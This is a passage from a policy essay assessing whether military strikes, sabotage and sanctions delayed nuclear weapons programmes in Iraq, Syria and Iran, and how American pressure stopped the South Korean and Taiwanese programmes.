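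Reiter argues that somebody would have intervened if Iraq had tried to make plutonium in the reactor. To make enough for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kg, in and out of a pool some 1,200 times, and French technicians worked there every day. This would also have used up fuel much faster than normal research did, so France would have noticed the extra demand and could have cut off the supply. The CIA concluded in 1983 that the most productive method, surrounding the core with uranium, would be hard for Iraq to hide from the French or the IAEA.

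The inspections were less secure than this suggests. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for some months after the Iranian raid of 1980, and the French technicians' contract ran only until 1989. In 1990 Saddam was willing to seize safeguarded fuel once he thought he needed a bomb quickly. So Osirak might have become more dangerous in the late 1980s, although France could still have withheld fuel.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Her evidence includes interviews after 2003 in which Jafar and other Iraqi scientists described a programme in "drift" in 1981, short of organisation and political direction. In a later Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she argues that Iraq meant to use Osirak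 to gain experience for a future reactor outside safeguards, which could have made plutonium on a larger scale.

Reiter's earlier work relied on memoirs by and interviews with four Iraqi scientists, and on testimony from Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995. These witnesses are not always reliable. One of the four, Khidhir Hamza, claimed that Saddam directly ordered a weapon in December 1979, which would make the programme look much less aimless. But Kamel called Hamza a "professional liar", and Albright, who had co-written an article with Hamza, came to think that he exaggerated. Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. He may well be right, but he ran the programme and had an obvious interest in blaming Israel for it.

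The captured records support the defenders' view that Saddam wanted a bomb, and the interviews support the critics' view that he had done little to organise the work. Both can be true, because a ruler may want a bomb for years without giving his scientists the money or authority to build one.

The timing of the expansion weakens the critics' argument. The Iraq Survey Group dates Iraq's first serious steps towards a nuclear infrastructure to the late 1980s, near the end of the war with Iran. Iraq signed the contract for Al Tarmiya almost six years after the raid and, by its own account, formally decided to build nuclear weapons only in 1988. The raid explains why Iraq set up a secret enrichment office so soon afterwards, but it explains less well why that office grew from hundreds of people to thousands, since the war with Iran and help from European firms also mattered.

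Kam's version requires Iraq to have diverted plutonium without losing its fuel supply, extracted it, and designed a working bomb, all by August 1990. Iraq still hadn't solved the design problems in 1991, and they would have delayed a plutonium bomb too. It is easier to believe a more modest version of the defence, in which Iraq could have learned to run Osirak, used that knowledge at a hidden reactor, and had plutonium some time in the 1990s.

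The critics are right that the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer only if Saddam would have let the programme drift for several more years had Israel left Osirak alone. He might have, because the war was draining his resources. But he was also building a large chemical arsenal, and his scientists had already begun to look at enrichment.

The raid probably delayed an Iraqi bomb very little, since Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. It is less clear that the raid brought a bomb closer. By 1990 Iraq was a few years from producing its own enriched uranium in quantity, and almost nobody outside the country was watching. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) judged that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Israel could hardly have counted on that invasion when it bombed Osirak.

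### Al Kibar

The Syrian reactor stood near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Syria had not told the IAEA about it and had hidden its shape behind false walls and a roof. In early 2007 Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was in Vienna. The photographs showed the inside of a gas-graphite reactor built much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. France had refused to sell Iraq a reactor of this type. American analysts matched the photographs with satellite images and were confident that the building was a reactor. They had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they couldn't find a plant for separating plutonium.

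President Bush declined to attack on that evidence, and Israel bombed the reactor on the night of 5 September 2007, before Syria had fueled it. Israel had issued no ultimatum, which would have given up the advantage of surprise, so the raid is not evidence of whether Syria would have believed a threat.

Israel's government did not confirm the attack until 2018, and its censors kept the story out of the Israeli press. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert and his advisers thought Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. Assad did not retaliate. He said that Israel had hit an unused military building, and his government cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. To justify a war, he would have had to explain what Israel had destroyed.

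The "severe blowback" that Bush had feared never came, but it is hard to know how much the silence mattered. Syria had not retaliated militarily for an Israeli air strike near Damascus in 2003, which Israel openly acknowledged. It also did nothing in April 2008, when American officials published the photographs. Syria's armed forces were much weaker than Israel's, which may be enough to explain its restraint.

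The IAEA visited the site once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused further access and said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month, its board found Syria in breach of its obligations. In 2025 the agency reported finding uranium particles at one of three other sites it suspected were linked to the reactor.

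### Why Syria did not rebuild

Syria's civil war, the most obvious explanation for why no new programme was found there, began in March 2011, three and a half years after the raid. Iraq had started its secret programme within about three months of the raid on its reactor. Something else must have held Syria back at first, or at least kept any new effort too small for anyone to find.

One likely reason is that Syria could not build the reactor on its own and had relied on North Korea for the design and much of the expertise. In October 2007, under pressure in talks over its own programme, North Korea promised not to transfer nuclear technology. Once the United States had published the photographs, any new shipment would also have been risky. The promise itself is weak evidence, because United Nations investigators later reported that North Korea went on sending Syria missile parts and materials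 that could be used for chemical weapons. North Korea may have been willing to help again, but a second reactor would have been much harder to hide than shipments of parts.

Syria also had few people who could have restarted its nuclear program without help. In +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, the Israeli analyst Yiftah Shapir says that a Syrian nuclear weapon would have needed decades of work by thousands of technicians the country did not have. Ramberg likewise attributes the raid's success to Syria's inability to rebuild. The policy brief on attacks on nuclear infrastructure argues more generally that a state at an early stage may find the burden of starting again unacceptable and suppliers hard to find, while a more advanced one has skilled people and powerful officials with an interest in carrying on.

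The civil war then made any recovery much less likely. The government lost control of most of Deir ez-Zor, and the Islamic State held the area around the ruins from 2014. Israeli officials have since argued that the raid kept a reactor out of jihadists' hands, a benefit nobody could have counted on in 2007.

### Two reactors, two outcomes

Each country relied mainly on one large reactor building above ground, which a few aircraft could destroy in minutes. Each also depended on a foreign supplier that did not replace the destroyed reactor. But Iraq had another route to a bomb, with oil money, trained physicists and an enrichment method it could take largely from published papers. No one has found a comparable alternative in Syria.

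The loss of oversight is a much stronger objection to the attack on Osirak than to the attack on Al Kibar. Osirak was a declared site with many foreigners on site, and destroying it removed the people best placed to notice what Iraq did next. Al Kibar was secret and had no inspectors to lose, and the publicity after the attack led to a single inspection there.

Saddam's and Assad's resolve is the hardest thing to compare. Records of Saddam's private meetings and his scientists' recollections show that he wanted a bomb before the raid and organised an effort to get one afterwards. There is no comparable record of what Assad wanted. He may have decided that another reactor was not worth another raid, in which case Israel's attack deterred him. Or he may have badly wanted another reactor but had no means of building it. An enforcer would expect very different results from attacking a country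 with thousands of its own nuclear engineers, depending on which explanation it accepted.

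## What have sabotage and bombing achieved in Iran?

Unlike Syria, Iran has many nuclear engineers of its own, factories that make centrifuges, and plants dug into mountains. It kept its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Western governments revealed a second one, at Fordow, in 2009. American intelligence agencies believe Iran stopped organised work on a weapon in 2003, but it went on enriching uranium. The United States and Israel have since tried almost everything short of an invasion to stop it, from malware to open war. In early December 2026 Iran had no known bomb, and nobody outside the country knew for certain where its most highly enriched uranium was.

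### Sabotage and assassination

In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, the first malware known to have destroyed industrial machinery. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. It probably reached the plant at Natanz on memory sticks, since the control computers there were not connected to the internet. It targeted the Siemens controllers that ran the centrifuges.

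The rotors in those centrifuges normally turn 1,064 times a second. Stuxnet sped them up to 1,410 for about 15 minutes, let them run normally for about a month, then slowed them almost to a stop before restoring their normal speed. These changes in speed strained the rotors until some broke. Stuxnet also sent normal-looking readings to the control room, so the engineers had reason to blame bad parts or their own mistakes.

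Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. IAEA inspectors counted about 4,900 machines enriching uranium in mid-2009, about 3,800 in January 2010 and more than 4,800 that November. Iran still made more low-enriched uranium per month in spring 2010 than a year earlier, apparently because the remaining machines ran better.

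American officials reportedly believed that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear program by eighteen months to two years. That estimate depends on how fast Iran would otherwise have expanded, which nobody can check, and the model of centrifuge it attacked broke down often even without sabotage. Stuxnet also could not serve as a warning to Iran while it remained secret. It came with no demand, and it worked only as long as the engineers did not know that anyone was attacking them.

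Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists linked to the nuclear programme. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later. Iran blamed Israel. The killings may have slowed some projects and deterred some recruits, but by 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, twice as many as before Stuxnet.

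### The 2015 deal and the American exit

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its reactor at Arak with concrete. Inspectors could monitor its centrifuge workshops, and for fifteen years it was not to enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. The American government estimated that Iran would now need about a year to make the material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

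The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to these limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless left the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step.

In the first section's model of the owner's choice, *a* is the chance that an owner is punished even after stopping. Iran had stopped a large part of its programme, and the United States punished it again anyway. Trump's reasons fit Pauly's account of how this happens, since the United States had several complaints against Iran and used the same sanctions for all of them.

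The sabotage also continued. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, and Iran announced it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons work before 2003. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections. After another explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran started enriching to 60%.

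These steps also had other causes. The parliament was considering the law before Fakhrizadeh died, and Iran wanted leverage to get the sanctions lifted. But after each attack, the programme became more dangerous and inspectors could see less of it.

### The strikes of June 2025

Trump opened new talks in April 2025 and gave Iran 60 days to make a deal. The main dispute was whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. By the end of May, Iran had made more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%.

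The American and Israeli intelligence services shared much of their evidence but drew different conclusions from it. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares their reported estimates. The Americans thought Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in a week or two, but would need at least three months to build a weapon it could deliver. Israel's foreign intelligence agency, the Mossad, thought Iran could put together a crude device in 15 days. American intelligence still held that Iran was not actively building a weapon.

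On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Israel started bombing Iran on 13 June, shortly before a planned sixth round of talks between Iran and the United States. Trump noted that the 60 days he had given Iran to make a deal had ended the day before.

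Iran seems to have expected an attack eventually. It had spent years digging deeper underground and had threatened to move its uranium if attacked. It was less prepared for an attack on the night it came, probably because another round of talks was coming and it thought it still had time. Israel's first strikes killed nine nuclear scientists and several of Iran's most senior commanders.

Israel had no bombs that could reach the deepest halls of Iran's nuclear sites. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, suggests that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu meant to draw the United States into the attack. The United States joined on 22 June, local time, when seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs designed to burrow into rock before exploding, and a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles.

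| Site | Purpose | Attacks in June 2025 | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | largest enrichment plant | Israel hit the above-ground plant and the power supply; the United States dropped two of the heavy bombs | the loss of power probably ruined about 15,000 centrifuges |
| Fordow | enrichment plant under a mountain | the United States dropped twelve heavy bombs, two into each of six holes | severe damage; the IAEA thinks it extremely unlikely that any centrifuges survived |
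| Isfahan | conversion of uranium to gas and metal; storage in tunnels | Israel bombed the conversion plants; American missiles hit the tunnel entrances | the plants were in ruins, but the tunnels probably survived |
| Arak | unfinished reactor | Israel bombed it | damaged |
| "Pickaxe Mountain", near Natanz | underground centrifuge factory, under construction | none | building work continued |

The United States could wreck the plants that had enriched Iran's uranium, but Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told senators that his forces could not destroy the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran probably kept most of it. Those tunnels lie even deeper than Fordow. Vice-President JD Vance described the aim as burying the uranium so that Iran could not enrich it further.

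Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the twelve days. It also attacked an American air base in Qatar, but warned the United States first. Trump then announced a ceasefire.

### How long was the delay?

Within two weeks of the strikes, officials had given estimates that ranged from months to many years.

| Who | When (2025) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked report made with "low confidence" | about 24 June | programme set back by "maybe a few months" |
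| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | ability to build nuclear weapons set back "by many years" |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | late June | "years" to rebuild the three main sites |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June | enrichment could resume in a "matter of months" |
| Pentagon | 2 July | programme set back by "one to two years" |

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Some of these estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Iran could need years to restore Natanz but only months to start enriching somewhere else. The Israeli estimate was also based on the assumption that Iran could not get at its enriched uranium.

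CSIS used two cases to estimate how long Iran might need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. In the first, Iran still has its 60% uranium and a hidden store of centrifuges. It might need six weeks to install nine groups of advanced centrifuges and another five to ten days to enrich the uranium, so the whole process might take one to three months. In the second, the 20% and 60% uranium is destroyed or out of reach, and Iran has to start from uranium enriched to 2–5%. It might then need six months to a year to build up its enrichment capacity, 10 to 12 weeks to install the centrifuges and one or two months to run them.

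CSIS estimates that the second case would take 6 to 12 months or more. If Iran had to take the steps one after another, they would take 9 to 17 months in total. Neither case includes the time needed to turn the material into a working weapon.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the fate of the uranium hardly mattered, because the strikes had destroyed the plant that could turn it into metal for a bomb. In *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran*, Grajewski (2025) expects the loss of the plant to slow Iran, but probably not for long. She describes the conversion as fairly simple chemistry and says Iran could rebuild the capability while it was restoring enrichment.

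The effect of killing scientists may last longer. An Israeli ambassador said Israel had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists in June 2025. Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 bomb, was among the dead. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* argues that much of what such people know comes from years of practice and cannot be learned from manuals. This argument is more plausible for weapon designers, of whom Iran probably has few, than for centrifuge engineers. But weapon design is also the hardest work for outsiders to observe, so nobody can yet say how much the killings slowed it.

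### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. Iran retaliated across the region. It hit targets in the Gulf states, including Amazon data centres, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. One drone attack killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

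The Jerusalem Post reported that the Institute for Science and International Security had studied satellite images and found that the strikes favoured sites it linked to weaponisation, the work of turning enriched uranium into a bomb. The institute found little new damage at the enrichment plants already destroyed in 2025. These weaponisation-linked sites included Min Zadai, a partly underground complex where, according to the Israeli military, scientists were developing weapon components; Taleghan 2, an explosives site that Israel had already destroyed in October 2024; and two universities. The institute concluded that the strikes had probably added significantly to the time Iran would need to finish a weapon.

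Bombing small laboratories makes sense if the enrichment plants were no longer working and the uranium was beyond reach, because building the weapon was then the main step left to disrupt. But small laboratories are easier to replace than an enrichment plant like Natanz. The evidence about what the laboratories were doing also comes largely from the governments that bombed them, and no inspector has visited the sites to check it.

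Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes its terms. Each country promised not to attack or threaten the other. Iran repeated its promise never to make nuclear weapons and agreed that, at a minimum, it would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States committed to ending all sanctions. The two governments left enrichment to a final deal, which they were to negotiate within 60 days unless they agreed to take longer.

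The memorandum is the best evidence that force won a concession from Iran. But Iran got a lot in return, including a promised fund for rebuilding, and its hold on the Strait of Hormuz also gave the United States reasons to settle.

The parties soon disagreed about what they had settled. On 22 June the United States announced that Iran would invite the inspectors back, and Vance called this the first step towards permanently ending an Iranian weapons programme. The same day, according to Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026), an Iranian spokesman denied any new commitment. About two weeks after the peace announcement, the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships and struck back. The 60 days ran out in August without a deal.

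The signals in November and early December were mixed. On 7 November, Euronews reported new US strikes on Iran and Trump's claim that talks were progressing, in *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). Four days later Iran's top security official repeated that no enriched uranium would leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. That position is compatible with the memorandum, which allows Iran to dilute the material at home.

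On 1 December Trump said the United States was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran "in any way, shape, or form", because Iran had not done what it was supposed to do (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). When reporters asked why a decision on Iran would have to wait until January, he replied that Iran was in very bad shape and that he wanted a lasting end to the conflict (Huang and Xu, 2026). Two days later he praised the American blockade of Iran's ports, which had turned back or redirected 163 ships, and said "we could end it very quickly".

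On 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran would stay in the talks despite the American attacks, according to RIA Novosti (2026). But he also said "There is no trust". ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the negotiations as stalled and reported that both sides were still exchanging strikes.

Iran can hardly doubt that the United States is willing to attack, but it can be much less sure what it would have to do to make the attacks stop, especially after Trump said he no longer wanted the agreement meant to settle that.

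### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. One bomb needs about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 22.5 kg of U-235. That much 60% uranium contains about 265 kg of U-235, enough for almost twelve bombs if enrichment wasted nothing, and for about ten in practice. Uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the enrichment work needed to reach 90%.

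Most of Iran's highly enriched uranium is probably at Isfahan. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount was in the tunnels there. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. That would leave at least 74 kg at Natanz, enough for one bomb and possibly two.

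The uranium is easy to move because Iran stores most of it as a gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still get to the stock at Isfahan through a narrow opening. The site is under constant surveillance from above, and by August 2026 satellite images had shown no attempt to retrieve the material and no sign that Iran was enriching again.

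Satellites are less useful where nobody knows which building to watch, as with the plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the IAEA told its members in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. The agency has also been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021, so it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran could install there.

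Inspectors would normally check such highly enriched uranium every month. In June 2026 the IAEA said it could give no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to AP's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Reuters reported on 19 November that Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025 (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, published in The Jerusalem Post). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

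Iran blames the inspectors' absence on the attacks and the threats of more. In a statement to IAEA members that month, it argued that the United States, which sits on the agency's board, would learn whatever the inspectors found, and that nothing guaranteed it would not use the information to choose targets. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections under threat as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, as Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) reported. The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning.

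Iran's worry about targeting is reasonable, because a report that located the uranium precisely would help an attacker bomb it or send commandos to it. Iran's stated reasons may be sincere, but secrecy also suits a government that wants to keep the option of building a nuclear weapon, and Iran had been restricting inspectors for more than four years before Israel attacked.

### Did the attacks make a bomb less likely?

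On one reading, the attacks destroyed capacity and demonstrated resolve. Iran had three working enrichment plants in June 2025 and appears to have had none since. CSIS found no rush to rebuild in the weeks after the first strikes, and Iran's above-ground centrifuge factories were still in ruins in August 2026. American presidents had talked of military options for two decades, and Iran could reasonably have suspected that they were bluffing until the attacks showed otherwise.

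Grajewski, writing days after the first American strikes, argued instead that the loss of inspections would matter longer than the damage. She also found that Iranian hard-liners and moderates were moving closer together. Many in the elite now saw the old policy of staying just short of a bomb as a mistake, because it had brought an attack without providing a deterrent. The strikes also made it harder to assure Iran that it would be safe if it cooperated. Araghchi said that the United States had "betrayed diplomacy mid-negotiation". In June 2025 Iran's parliament passed a law barring inspectors until Iran received assurances that its nuclear sites and scientists would be safe.

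The first section's model is consistent with both readings. Suppose the enforcer is certain to act, so that r = 1, and the other numbers are those for a strong threat (B = 100, L = 150, d = 0.8, s = 0.7). An owner who trusts the enforcer's promise of restraint stops, because the left side is 176, well above 100. But an owner who puts *a* above about 0.51 continues, even though it has no doubt about the threat. If losing the inspectors pushes d below about 0.45, the owner continues even if it trusts the promise completely. Israel's spies and American satellites may well keep d above that level in Iran, but they would have to do so without inspectors on the ground.

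Two wars have delayed an Iranian bomb only modestly, according to estimates. Before June 2025, American analysts thought Iran needed at least three months to build a deliverable weapon once it had the fissile material. In August 2026, James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought it could produce a bomb in less than a year, and perhaps "substantially less". Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year just to make the material. The deal's limits were temporary, and some would have been expiring by now. But while the deal lasted, it seems to have kept Iran at least as far from a bomb as the bombing has, and inspectors could check that Iran was complying.

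It is harder to judge what Iran would have done without the attacks. It was already stockpiling uranium enriched to 60%, and Israel believed Iran had restarted some weapons research by 2024. A delay of several months was worth much more if Iran was about to build a bomb than if it meant to stop just short of building one indefinitely.

The most useful evidence would be a count of the cylinders. If inspectors found all 440.9 kg behind blocked tunnels, the long gap in monitoring would have done little harm. If enough for a bomb or two were missing, the attacks would have left outsiders searching for material they could check every month until the bombing began. Inspectors would also need to see inside Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan plant that Iran declared but has never let them visit.

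Records of what Iran's leaders ordered, and when, would help to settle the question of motive, especially records about the Min Zadai complex. If Israel is right that the complex was part of an effort to recover after June 2025, the first campaign did not deter weapons work and may have encouraged it. An order from before that June would instead suggest that the bombing interrupted a project already under way. If Min Zadai had nothing to do with weapons, one of the main nuclear targets of the second war was chosen by mistake.

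The United States could test whether distrust keeps Iran from complying without waiting for the archives to open. It could offer to lift the blockade in stages as Iran diluted its uranium under supervision, so that neither government had to rely on the other for long. Acceptance would suggest that distrust of American promises had been the main obstacle, while refusal, even with the attacks suspended, would suggest that Iran wants the uranium more than it fears being cheated.

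## When has pressure worked without an attack?

In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan, both American allies, worked towards nuclear weapons, and the United States got both to stop without bombing them. Both relied on it for things it could withhold, such as loans, reactor fuel and soldiers. Libya had no such ties to the United States, but gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil, but later built a bomb.

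### South Korea

South Korea's President Park Chung-hee turned to nuclear weapons when American soldiers began to leave. In 1970 President Richard Nixon announced that he would withdraw one of the two American divisions in South Korea. That August, Park set up two bodies that would later oversee nuclear weapons work. American nuclear weapons stayed in the country throughout, so *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) concludes that it was the loss of troops that alarmed him. In late 1974 Park authorised a programme to develop nuclear weapons technology, according to a CIA report described in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*.

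The United States learned of South Korea's nuclear weapons programme almost at once. In November 1974 American officials noted that South Korea was acquiring a type of Canadian reactor from which it could easily divert material. India had tested a nuclear device that May, using plutonium from another Canadian reactor. In December the American embassy in Seoul reported that South Korea had decided to begin the first stages of a weapons programme. South Korea was also negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant.

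American officials under President Gerald Ford wanted South Korea to drop the French plant and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their most specific threat was to withhold a loan that South Korea needed from the Export-Import Bank, an American government lender, to build a power reactor called Kori 2. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, also asked a South Korean official whether his country was willing to risk its access to American technology and the wider partnership.

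Lanoszka explains that the loan mattered so much because South Korea was counting on nuclear power to reduce its dependence on imported energy. Its coal and oil imports had each grown twentyfold between 1960 and 1975, and by the early 1970s it imported more than half of its energy. The United States supplied most of the reactor fuel on the world market outside the communist countries. It also persuaded Canada and France to help, so South Korea could not simply buy what it needed elsewhere.

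Ford combined this pressure with a promise to Park in November 1974 that American troops would stay. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger later blocked Pentagon plans to reorganise those troops because any change might send the wrong signal. In May 1976 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned his South Korean counterpart that the United States might review "the entire spectrum" of relations. Lanoszka considers this warning too vague to count as a threat to end the alliance.

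South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, ended its talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, but some of the work continued. Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 after campaigning to withdraw all American ground troops, which revived the fear that had started the programme. He eventually dropped the plan, but South Korea was still breaking safeguards rules in the early 1980s.

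This case is limited evidence that pressure works, because the programme was at an early stage and therefore easy to give up. It is also hard to know what Park thought of the American threats, because South Korea's archives contain few documents on the weapons project, according to the Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History*.

### Taiwan

Taiwan began its nuclear programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a Canadian research reactor of the same type as India's and repeatedly tried to get a reprocessing plant, but the United States objected. In 1976, after reports that Taiwan was secretly separating plutonium, its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised that Taiwan would not do any reprocessing. American experts then visited Taiwan's laboratories and were not reassured. In 1977 the Carter administration made Taiwan temporarily shut down the reactor and give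 up any work on enrichment or reprocessing.

The United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, so it could no longer threaten to withdraw troops. But Taiwan still relied on the United States for weapons and for fuel for its power reactors, which produced about half of the island's electricity by the mid-1980s.

Taiwan's military scientists nevertheless resumed their work in secret. One of them, Chang Hsien-yi, was deputy director of the institute that ran the research reactor and had been a CIA informant for years. In January 1988 he defected to the United States with evidence that the institute was building a laboratory to separate plutonium. Chiang, by then president, died that month. American officials immediately demanded that his successor, Lee Teng-hui, close the reactor for good and abandon the laboratory, and he agreed.

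Taiwan had depended just as heavily on American fuel and weapons in 1987, when it was still breaking its promise. Chang's defection made the work impossible to deny, although the change of president may also have made the work easier to give up. The political scientist Julia Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the earlier American threats but continued anyway. It may have thought it could hide the work, or feared that the United States would abandon it even if it complied.

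### Threatening to abandon an ally

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) studies West Germany's pursuit of nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969. Gerzhoy argues that protecting an ally is often not enough to stop it wanting a bomb, because the ally can never be sure its protector will come when needed. The protector may also have to threaten to leave unless the ally gives up its programme, and promise to stay if it does. This is more likely to work the more the ally needs the protection, because an ally that cannot defend itself would be risking its survival for a weapon it does not yet have.

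By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. West Germany was one of them, even though it hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and its own forces had physical access to American nuclear weapons. In *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) finds the German evidence convincing but says the theory is unclear about how much assurance an ally needs. When President Lyndon Johnson abandoned a plan for a jointly run NATO nuclear force, West Germany became interested in its own weapons again, although the American troops were still there.

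Lanoszka's more basic objection is that if an ally wants a bomb because it fears abandonment, a threat to abandon it should make it want the bomb more. In the terms of the owner's choice from the first section, the threat raises the loss L that the ally would suffer for continuing, but it also makes the bomb more valuable (B) and the promise of protection less believable (which raises *a*). Lanoszka therefore thinks a protector should threaten to withhold economic and technological help. Refusing a loan for a reactor hurts an ally without leaving it less safe from its enemies.

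The evidence from South Korea fits Lanoszka's view better. The United States made a specific threat about the loan and a vague one about the alliance, and it promised not to withdraw its troops. South Korean interest in a bomb revived when Carter planned to withdraw them anyway. The threat to the loan was probably also easier to believe, since refusing credit would have harmed the United States little, while abandoning South Korea could have led to another Korean war. Still, South Korean officials are unlikely to have separated the two threats completely, and Sneider's warning covered security as well as money.

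### Sanctions that were never needed

Sanctions have rarely stopped nuclear programmes that had already started. In Miller's data, they did so in only three of 22 cases, or about 14%. Matthew Fuhrmann cites this figure in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. The failures include American sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and on Pakistan in 1977 and 1978.

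Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record misses the main effect of sanctions. From the late 1970s, American law required penalties for states that took certain steps towards a bomb, which made the threat of sanctions more credible. Governments that depended on American trade, aid or protection could see that they would risk losing it if they started a nuclear programme, so they didn't start one. The governments that started anyway were mostly those with little to lose, and sanctions on them usually failed.

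An example with invented numbers shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose 40 governments want a bomb, and 30 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions keeps 28 of those 30 from starting. The other two misjudge the risk and start, as do all ten that do not depend on the United States. Sanctions then stop the two dependent programmes but none of the other ten. Counting only the cases in which the United States imposed sanctions gives two successes in twelve, or 17%, even though the policy kept 30 of the 40 governments from getting a bomb.

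The visible record would look the same if those 28 governments had never wanted a bomb. Miller therefore compared states that depended on the United States with states that did not, before and after the new laws, using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000. He found that dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the laws were in place. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the following decades, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. None of the later ones was firmly aligned with the United States.

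Sanctions can still stop a running programme if the state did not expect them or if they hurt more than it expected. According to Miller, South Korea and Taiwan did not expect sanctions, since both had started their programmes before Congress passed the sanctions laws. This helps explain why American pressure worked on them when sanctions so often failed elsewhere.

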